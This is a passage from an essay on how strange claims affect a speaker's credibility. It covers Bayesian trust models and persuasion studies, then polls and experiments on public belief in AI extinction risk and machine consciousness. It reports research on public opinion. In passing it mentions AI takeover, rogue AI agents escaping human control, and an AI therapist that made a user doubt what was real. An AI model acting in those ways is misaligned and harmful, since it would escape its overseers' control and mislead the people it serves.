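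The person who gave this advice did not think the evidence for it was "all that strong", and called for research into how weird each of the movement's beliefs seems to outsiders. This modesty was appropriate, because Hollander's theory supports the idea that deviations use up some of a person's credit with a group, but not that the supply of credit is fixed or that people will take a vegan's opinions on immigration less seriously because of his diet.

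### Judging the claim and the speaker together

A listener who doesn't care about conformity may still think less of someone who makes a strange claim, because the claim seems likely to be false and reliable people seldom say false things. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two mathematical models in which a listener uses Bayes' rule to revise her belief in the claim and her trust in the speaker at the same time.

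Suppose a listener is 80 per cent sure that a speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker issues a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. An unreliable speaker warns with probability 0.2 either way, so his warnings give no information about the danger. The table shows how many warnings she would hear in a million such cases, for different prior probabilities of the danger.

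| | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable speaker, real danger | 720 | 144,000 |
| Reliable speaker, no danger | 7,992 | 6,400 |
| Unreliable speaker, real danger | 40 | 8,000 |
| Unreliable speaker, no danger | 39,960 | 32,000 |
| All warnings | 48,712 | 190,400 |

With the lower prior, only 8,712 of the 48,712 warnings come from reliable speakers, so her trust in the speaker falls from 80 per cent to about 18 per cent. Only 760 of the warnings concern real dangers, so her belief in the danger rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. With the higher prior, her trust stays near 79 per cent and her belief reaches about 80 per cent, even though the speaker does exactly the same thing in both cases.

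The general formulas use five quantities. Her initial trust is *t* and her prior is *p*. A reliable speaker warns of a real danger with probability *a* and of an unreal one with probability *b*, and an unreliable speaker warns with probability *u*. The overall probability of a warning is then

W = t[pa + (1 − p)b] + (1 − t)u

and after hearing one she should have

trust = t[pa + (1 − p)b] ÷ W

belief = p[ta + (1 − t)u] ÷ W

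Both answers come from a single calculation, so she must not run it twice on the same warning, which would be another way of counting the claim's oddness more than once. If she lowers her trust to 18 per cent and then uses that figure to judge the warning again, her belief in it will be about 0.2 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent.

But she should use the lower figure when judging whatever the speaker says next. Suppose he then warns of a second, unrelated danger, to which she gives a prior probability of 20 per cent. After hearing his warning, she will think the danger about 33 per cent likely to be real, whereas she would have said 80 per cent if he had not mentioned the first one. This is the best argument for making few strange claims, and it doesn't assume that she is prejudiced against them.

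Trust can also grow when a speaker's warnings come true. After she has seen one come true, her trust in him rises from 80 to about 95 per cent, and after three it exceeds 99 per cent. If he issues the strange warning after those three, he keeps 95 per cent of her trust, and her belief in the danger rises to nearly 8 per cent. This is a much better result, but it is close to the most he can achieve, since even the fully trusted panel in the earlier example raised her belief hardly any further.

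The size of the loss depends heavily on how often she thinks unreliable people issue such warnings. If fear of ridicule silences everyone who hasn't thought hard about the subject, *u* might be 0.01 rather than 0.2. Then her trust would rise slightly, to 81 per cent, and her belief would reach almost 7 per cent. Someone who has met many doomsayers and someone who has met none could hear the same warning and reasonably revise their opinions of the speaker in opposite directions.

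These formulas use only the listener's prior and have no term for strangeness, so a claim that is taboo but fairly plausible should reduce the speaker's credibility almost not at all. If it reduces his credibility a lot, his listeners are probably punishing him for breaking the rules, as Hollander's fraternity did.

### How far a speaker can go

Choo (1960), in *Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change*, observed that researchers had mostly studied two influences on persuasion separately: the speaker's credibility and how far the message departs from the audience's own view. Choo's doctoral experiment varied both. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) also varied both in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, starting from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable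 when their beliefs clash and look for a way to reduce the discomfort. A listener who disagrees with a speaker can change her mind or decide that he isn't worth listening to. The second option is easier if she already thought little of him.

The subjects in this experiment ranked stanzas of poetry and then read a more favourable opinion of a stanza they had disliked. Some believed the opinion came from T. S. Eliot, others that it came from a student at a teachers' college. The further Eliot's supposed opinion was from their own, the more they changed their minds. The student also persuaded them more as the gap widened, but only up to a point, after which she became less persuasive.

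Bochner and Insko looked for this turning point in 1966 with a claim that ranged from ordinary to bizarre. Their subjects read an argument that people need only a certain number of hours of sleep a night, from eight down to zero. The argument changed opinions most at about three hours when it came from the director of a YMCA, and at about one hour when it came from a physiologist with a Nobel Prize. Even the physiologist's argument was less persuasive at zero hours than at one.

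Opinions predictably changed more at first as the message became more extreme, since a reader who sleeps for eight hours can move only an hour towards a recommendation of seven. The turning point is more informative because it suggests that high credibility lets a speaker say stranger things before they count against him, as both Hollander's theory and the joint calculation imply. But people can change their minds about a poem without spending anything, whereas accepting a warning of catastrophe may mean paying for precautions.

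### Do unexpected claims lower trust?

Collins and colleagues measured trust directly in 131 people, recruited largely through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden. Participants rated the reliability of six speakers from 0 to 10, before and after learning of a claim each speaker had made. One speaker, Michael, was described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. His remedy for a severe cough was plenty to drink in the expected version and valium in the unexpected one.

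Expected claims raised the speakers' ratings by about 0.45 points on average. Unexpected claims lowered them by about 1.12 points, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.80 and 1.43. Participants marked speakers down for claims that sounded unlikely, even though they had no proof that the claims were false.

The replication was less clear. Seventy-nine people recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk rated speakers on five of the six topics. Expected claims again raised the ratings, by about half a point. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2 points, and the range of likely values, from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, was too wide to show whether there was any effect. The unexpected claims may not have been unexpected enough. Before hearing who had made them, a separate Mechanical Turk group rated these claims an average of 4.3 out of 10 for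 how convincing they were, compared with 3.0 in the Swedish sample.

In the last experiment, 416 people judged a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks. Some had first read an expected or an unexpected claim by the same speaker, but nobody was asked about his reliability. Those who had read an unexpected claim rated the neutral one 0.64 points lower than those who had read an expected claim. So an unexpected claim about coughs, for example, does seem to affect how people judge the speaker's next claim about heart attacks. It is less certain that the unexpected claim itself lowered the rating, because the comparison with people who had read no earlier claim was inconclusive by the standard Collins and colleagues had adopted.

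They also found that an unreliable speaker can make people believe a claim less. In two experiments with 99 and 79 people, participants rated a claim before and after learning who had made it. A reliable speaker raised their belief by about 2 points, while an unreliable one lowered it by 0.7 points in the first experiment and 1.7 in the second. Participants treated the unreliable speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. In the worked example above, an unreliable speaker's warning contains no information, so it can't harm his cause. But if real listeners react as these participants did, a warning from someone they consider a crank could leave them more confident that there is no danger. However, some of the unreliable speakers may have seemed to have a motive. People might doubt a drug addict who recommends valium for reasons that wouldn't apply to an eccentric physicist.

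These experiments show that improbable claims can damage trust, but they are weaker evidence about strange ones. Recommending valium for a cough is bad advice but not a bizarre topic. To isolate the effect of strangeness, an experimenter would need pairs of claims that people consider equally likely but not equally normal to talk about.

### Should people ration their odd views?

Critics of the advice on weirdness points most often object that the supply isn't fixed. One reader of the 2014 essay noticed that his workmates tolerated more eccentricity from him because he was efficient and helpful, though people outside work did not, as Hollander would have expected. Other critics within effective altruism have argued that the movement should earn more credit instead of saving what it has. As examples of people who earned it, they cite Elon Musk, whose reusable rockets made people more willing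 to believe in his next odd project, and those who warned of a pandemic before 2020.

The joint calculation also shows that warnings that come true can add a great deal to a speaker's credibility. But a speaker can't gain credibility from a warning of human extinction coming true. They have to gain it through smaller predictions or other work, and an audience may not accept success in one field as evidence of good judgement in another.

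A second objection is that trying to seem normal can backfire. Emery Cooper, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that people who try to make themselves less weird may come across as weirder. Cooper also considers the points budget a rather poor model, especially for hobbies and physical appearance, because likeability is messier than that. Cooper's main concern is psychological harm. Cooper had long been afraid of being disliked for being weird, and had taken comfort in the thought that being liked was not the goal. After Cooper learned about weirdness points, every odd habit seemed to harm the whole movement and so make the world worse. People who can't help standing out, for instance because they are autistic, may conclude that they have used up their points before they speak.

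Cooper accepts that the idea has some merit for people who work in policy or speak to the public. That distinction seems sensible, because a witness before a parliamentary committee has only a short time to make an impression on people who know nothing else about her, while a volunteer's friends have years to get to know him and will judge him on much more than his strangest opinion.

An odd belief can also win people over. A vegan who donates to unusual causes may find it easier to interest other vegans in them than a meat-eater would, because they already share an unpopular belief. Another reader of the essay, who sometimes wore a dress in public as a man, found that it made socially progressive people think better of him, and they were the group most likely to listen to him anyway. Both theories can explain this. Hollander held that people have a separate balance with each group, and in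 the Bayesian calculation a belief the listener already shares counts as an expected claim, which raises her trust in the speaker. The drawback is that such a speaker does best with people who are already unusual. To persuade a finance ministry, he would have to learn what its officials consider odd.

### Concealment

Speakers can ration their strange claims without misleading anybody. Someone who favours both tax credits and a basic income, for example, can campaign only for tax credits. But one reader went further and suggested that if someone else proposes a weird idea you already agree with, you might hide your agreement and then pretend in public to be convinced. This is underhand, a possibility the reader also raised. Another reader objected even to the sales techniques, arguing that they exploit biases which an honest speaker would help people overcome.

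Honesty aside, whether hiding a concern protects a speaker's credibility depends on how likely the audience already thinks the danger is. Suppose that the listener from the joint example would have only 5 per cent trust in a speaker after catching him in a deception. If her prior for the strange danger is 0.001, an open warning lowers her trust by 62 points and discovery would lower it by 75, so hiding his concern preserves more trust on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 83 per cent. If her prior is 0.2, an open warning lowers her trust by only 1 point, so hiding preserves more trust only if the chance of discovery is below about 1.3 per cent. Speakers who overestimate how absurd they sound will therefore hide concerns they could safely have voiced.

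Hiding a strange belief is risky, even though the first of these results seems to strongly support doing so. Speakers do have reason to fear being open, since critics of the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler damaged his standing. But people who run campaigns leave emails, old essays and former colleagues that could expose them. If each of twenty acquaintances has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Exposure would also hurt the speaker's allies, because anyone who learned that he had hidden his real reason for supporting a policy would start to wonder whether they had done the same.

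*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for organisations that work on existential risk, recommends transparency as one way to build credibility. It gives the example of a group that warns about lung cancer but takes money from a tobacco company, which will make people more sceptical of its message even if the message is sound. A hidden belief could have the same effect as hidden funding. If a group lobbies for laboratory safety because it fears human extinction but conceals that fear, officials who find out will wonder what else it has concealed, even if its arguments about laboratories are excellent.

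Concealment also does collective harm. If everyone who worries about a strange danger keeps quiet to protect their credit, listeners will take the silence as evidence that there is nothing to worry about. The subject then stays strange, and the next person who considers speaking risks losing just as much credit. People with a lot of credit can do the most to reduce that risk, and on Hollander's account they also lose the least by trying.

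Critics of rationing also worry that a movement that presents itself as perfectly normal will attract people who want a normal group and may have no patience with the odd thinkers it was founded to listen to. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A speaker can avoid most of these problems by leading with reasons familiar to his audience and answering truthfully when someone asks about the rest. He will still lose some credibility when asked, but nobody will be able to accuse him of denying his beliefs.

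## Experiments and polls on AI and human extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. If the public found the idea ridiculous, most people should have rejected the statement, but most Americans accepted it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed in a national poll in 2023. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.)

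Agreement depends on who is polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70 per cent agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40 per cent did. The two national polls differ by 11 points despite identical wording, so a gap of a few points between two polls means little.

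### Why people disagreed in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then recruited another 1,101 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers. Its researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. Some comments gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
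| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people dismissed the danger as science fiction. One thought that those who worry about AI "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Far more thought that climate change or war mattered more, or that AI was still too weak to worry about. One person couldn't get Apple's Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later.

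These comments suggest that strangeness explains only a small part of the disagreement, but the figure of 2.9 per cent is probably too low. Almost a quarter of the comments denied that AI would cause extinction, often without giving a reason, and someone who found the claim absurd might well write a bare denial like that. One person who trusted in human control also called the risk "really far-fetched". Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree and may make up a reason afterwards. People who find the subject silly also have a motive to give a more respectable reason, such as climate change.

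Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone who objects to the comparison might still support precautions against AI. The comparison may make extinction from AI sound like a normal subject for governments, but it also encourages people to rank it against dangers they already fear. Other priorities were mentioned by 43 per cent of younger people, compared with 28 per cent of older people.

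People who objected in 2023 that AI was not yet a threat were judging the systems of that time. That objection should become less common as AI improves, even if the idea of extinction sounds as strange as ever. A rise in concern since 2023 would therefore not show that the idea had come to seem less strange.

### What Americans said in 2026

In several 2026 polls about AI and the end of humanity, the share of Americans who expressed belief or concern ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters. The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

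In mid-September the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news organisation Politico. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it and 26 per cent a moderate risk. Politico added these together and reported that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

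These results may all be right, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can truthfully say that it is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that she is very concerned. The September polls also followed warnings about rogue AI agents and warnings from people inside AI companies, so they may have measured a temporary peak in concern. None of them repeated the 2023 question, so they can't show how much opinion has changed since then. The Quinnipiac University Poll did repeat a March question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had barely changed.

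When pollsters list several dangers, extinction tends to come last. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 54 per cent that it would increase inequality and 33 per cent that it would cause extinction. People might rank extinction last because it is the strangest danger on the list, but sensible judgements of probability would also lead them to rank it last. Most scenarios in which AI kills everybody involve some hacking, and AI could also hack computers without killing everybody.

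The same ambiguity affects a question about who will do the harm. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. People may have chosen humans because a human villain is a more familiar idea than a hostile program, or because many humans already want to do harm.

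Public support for precautions suggests that people don't find the danger laughable. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers. Concerns about "human control" can include much milder problems than extinction, though, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that gives bad advice.

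One participant, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, and said that "people relate to that". This is only one man's remark, but it suggests that science fiction can make a danger seem familiar as well as silly.

### Agreement without salience

*Salience* is how high people rank an issue among important problems, which is different from whether they agree that it is a problem. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI in their top two.

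Only about 2 per cent of voters both thought that AI would probably wipe out humanity and put it in their top two issues. Among voters who expected extinction, about 7 per cent put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of other voters. The figures are rounded, so this comparison is rough, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

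Strangeness could explain this if people who privately believe in the danger feel silly naming it as a political priority, though a pollster was unlikely to laugh at them. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt the Republicans when it happened in 2022. Abortion is a normal political issue, so voters can be slow to act on an opinion even when it isn't strange.

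Jain's poll contains another sign that experience matters. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one for software engineering or manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI.

Other measures of salience give higher figures. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). Many of them described scenarios in which AI takes control. The gap between a third and 6 per cent does not necessarily mean that Americans care less, because the questions differed. People who can list only two issues have little room for anything beyond the cost of living and one other grievance, while a question about the next five years encourages people to think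 about new technology.

In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The annual survey had not asked about AI before, as *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out, so it can't show whether these fears have risen, although Marketplace's presenter spoke of AI climbing the ranks. The margin of error also makes the order of the third to tenth fears uncertain. The other AI fears that Marketplace mentions from the top 25 concern the environment, work and personal relationships rather than extinction.

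### Do arguments and warnings change minds?

The simplest way to measure how a warning affects the person who hears it is to ask for a probability, show them the warning and ask again. Polls taken at different times can't show this effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal 2024 study of this kind, with about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave the probability again.

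In the main round, 65 per cent of people gave the same answer twice, 20 per cent (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate and 15 per cent (roughly 75) lowered it. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large or larger between the two groups would still arise about one time in fifteen. The average estimate was about 24 per cent, and the arguments raised it by only about 1.3 points.

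One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was framed as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to the production of music. People rated all the arguments between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling they were, and the control ranked third. Yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Evidently, people's ratings of how compelling an argument is are a poor guide to whether it has persuaded them.

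The ranking of the real arguments fits the idea that strangeness puts people off. Arguments about normal human activities getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a hostile newcomer, such as a second intelligent species. But only about 45 people read each argument. On average, nine would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so different answers from two or three people could change the ranking.

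The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A reader of the study pointed out that it told people experts put a substantial probability on extinction, for example 5 per cent, when the median respondent had started at 11 per cent. Someone who trusts experts and learns that their figure is lower than her own has good reason to lower hers. The result may therefore not be the bad news it seems for campaigns that rely on lists of eminent signatories.

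AI Impacts at first listed counterarguments under each argument. Only 40 people read these versions, of whom 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The drop in the first round is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rounds were run separately, and people were not randomly assigned to read an argument with or without its counterarguments.

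People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, suggested that the buttons for very small probabilities made low answers seem socially acceptable. If he is right, answers to polls about extinction depend partly on what seems normal to say, as well as on what people believe.

People at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard about an hour of discussion instead of reading a paragraph. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Most people did not change their estimate, as was true of most readers of the short arguments. But more than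 four in five of those who did change their estimate raised it, a far more lopsided split than AI Impacts found.

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was only a move to the next of the seven ranges people could choose from. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and they had started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so they were not simply catching up. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

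*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no control group, and Soares, who gave the talk, wrote it with Kestin. About 180 people attended, but only half filled in both surveys, and another 40 answered only the first. If some of those 40 left because the talk annoyed them, the true effect was smaller than measured. Those who stayed may have wanted to be polite after an hour with Soares, although the surveys were anonymous. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The event shows that a very blunt warning can persuade newcomers who chose to hear it, but the surveys couldn't measure how many people saw the event's title and stayed at home.

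Hired readers are a better test because they don't choose the subject themselves. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They analysed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

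Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's impact on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI. The survey had no question about extinction. The analysis compared readers only with their own earlier answers, so it doesn't rule out an effect from taking the survey twice.

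In a larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that stories about extinction distract the public from harms AI already does, such as reproducing prejudices. In three experiments with 10,800 people in all, they randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger or described its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

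This is the best evidence that extinction warnings can raise concern despite their strange subject, because it comes from a large sample with random assignment. But people reported their concern soon after reading the headlines, so the result doesn't show whether they would still feel it a month later or do anything about it.

### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that extinction is the wrong subject for campaigners who want people to act. In the study, 1,063 Americans judged which of 18 messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most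 and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

Jobs came first, children also did very well, and extinction came last. This result was broadly consistent across groups. Extinction was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most of them, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so it was not the weakest "across all demographics", as it was according to the study's abstract.

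The method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, which shows which ones they prefer. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to give high marks to everything. But the method measures only relative preference. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some themes would have ranked above others even if all 18 messages had persuaded people to contact their representatives, or if none had affected anybody.

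Absolute ratings can give a very different impression of the same opinions than forced choices do. In the Associated Press poll, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers got about the same support, because people could call both important. Someone who cares a great deal about both, but slightly more about jobs, would choose jobs every time if forced to pick one.

People also had to predict their own behaviour, and the study's focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead more people to retrain than to take political action. AI Impacts' respondents also found the control argument about music about as compelling as the real ones, which is another reason not to treat such judgements as a measure of persuasion.

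Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message on mental health, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they tested only a small number of the possible messages.

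The four authors work in advocacy and communications, and have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters. But they also write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were not looking for a reason to think extinction unimportant. They argue that laws passed because of smaller harms could also help prevent a catastrophe, for example by requiring safety tests.

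As further evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. It polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. They concede that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting political action.

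This evidence makes it plausible that extinction is a poor subject for a petition, but it does not show that extinction messages are useless, let alone that strangeness is the problem. A threat to a reader's job is less strange than extinction, but it is also closer in time, easier to picture and more likely to affect her personally. The theme of weapons of mass destruction is a closer match, since it also involves death on a huge scale, and it did somewhat better. But weapons were in the news, and the theme's strongest supporters, the oldest people and Trump voters, may have liked it because they care about national security.

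### Does fear of death explain the result?

Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the failure of extinction messages with *terror management theory*, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves against anxiety by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A message like "everyone dies" would then catch their attention, but they would push it away. If this is right, the message puts people off because it is unpleasant rather than because it is strange.

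The evidence for the theory is weak. In the Many Labs 4 project, several laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and could not reproduce the result, with or without advice from the original researchers. This makes the theory a risky basis for explaining other things, though it does not refute every study in a large literature. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to warnings about AI.

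The study's own findings also fit the theory badly. Stories of teenagers killing themselves are about death, yet the public searched for them eagerly, and people in the focus groups kept bringing them up. A stranger's suicide may not remind people of their own death as extinction does, but nuclear war surely does, and the study cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, as one that roused the public. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That explanation relies on familiarity, and if familiarity can overcome the fear of death, perhaps unfamiliarity was the real obstacle.

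The persuasion experiments also count against the theory. Readers of the Doomsday packet did not become more optimistic about AI, and the catastrophic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments increased concern. Defensive people might have been expected to become less concerned.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic to them. They cite research that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is hard to do with a swarm of molecular machines. Either of these could make a warning less persuasive even if everyone considered it a normal thing to discuss. Finally, they worry that films such as *The Matrix* have made an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains" rather than serious policy. This last explanation does depend on strangeness,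 but they didn't test it either.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies how strange an AI warning sounds while keeping the danger the same. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because without one, every result about extinction messages has several possible explanations.

The main part of Hou and colleagues' study comes closest, since it changed the wording of a text and kept its content. The 718 participants read about either the language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Each text had two versions, one that described the technology in human terms and one that did not. For example, one version referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures of opinion, including concern about losing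 control of AI. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no difference on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

The wording made little difference, whereas the Doomsday packet, which had different content, changed some opinions a good deal. Campaigners may therefore worry too much about vocabulary. However, "a computer that thinks" is hardly a bizarre expression, and the texts were neutral explanations that gave readers nothing alarming to dismiss. A red-eyed robot on the cover of a report about extinction could still seriously damage the report's credibility.

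A researcher could test this by writing two versions of one warning, with the same mechanism, probability, date, number of deaths and source. One would have a picture of a robot and use words like "superintelligence" and "takeover". The other would have a photograph of a data centre and describe a loss of control over automated systems. A separate group would rate both versions beforehand, to check that they seemed about equally probable but differed in how normal they would be to mention at work.

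The experiment should measure more than belief. It could also record whether people choose to keep reading, where they rank the danger among other problems, and whether they donate part of their payment to a group working on it. Strangeness might stop people from reading on or donating even if it doesn't change how likely they think the danger is.

A third version, in which AI permanently takes power from humans but lets them live in comfort, could test whether people resist the idea of extinction because they fear death. This outcome is no less strange than extinction, so people should resist the idea about as much if strangeness is the obstacle, and accept it as a possibility more readily if the obstacle is fear of death.

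Such an experiment would not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose that 25 per cent of people would donate after reading the strange version and 30 per cent after reading the ordinary one. A researcher would need about 1,250 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is about 2,500 people in total, fewer than The Argument polled in six days.

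## Experiments and surveys on conscious machines

People who hear a warning that software may suffer can doubt that there would be any victims, which nobody doubts about human extinction. They can accept every claim about how a program works and behaves and still deny that it has experiences. Researchers have therefore mostly asked whether people believe that machines are or could become conscious, and less often whether people would care.

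### A colleague called Emma

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* (2025), Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola report one main and four supplementary experiments with 3,455 participants in total. They preregistered all five, recording their plans before collecting data. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola described the main experiment, which had more than 1,000 American participants.

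Participants imagined that they lived in the year 2100 and met a new colleague, Emma, on an hour-long video call. She was shy at first, then talked about her life and dreams. They learned only afterwards that she was an AI, built to look, behave and express feelings exactly like a human. They rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which she had "real feelings", and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human.

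The human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a little less, the ant roughly 45 and ChatGPT roughly 10. Each participant read one of six versions of the story, chosen at random. In the plainest version, Emma scored only just above ChatGPT.

| What the story added | Emma's average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond human looks and behaviour | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
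| A year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| Her mind is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| A robot body that nobody can tell from a human one | Level with the ant |
| She used to be human, and surgeons replaced her brain with chips, neuron by neuron | Above the ant, but nearer to it than to the chimpanzee |

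The versions were cumulative, so the experiment measured the effect of a copied brain only when experts already vouched for Emma and she was already a friend. A copied brain might have a larger or smaller effect on its own. The last version had the largest effect but changed several things at once. In it, Emma is a friend from childhood, keeps her own living body, and confirms at every stage of the operation that she feels the same. Any of these changes could account for most of the effect.

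The last version got the highest ratings, even though swapping a friend's brain for chips is probably the most bizarre event in any of the six. This suggests that strangeness by itself did not lower the ratings. People seem to have cared more about whether Emma had once been a person than about how odd her story was, although the versions also differed in many other ways.

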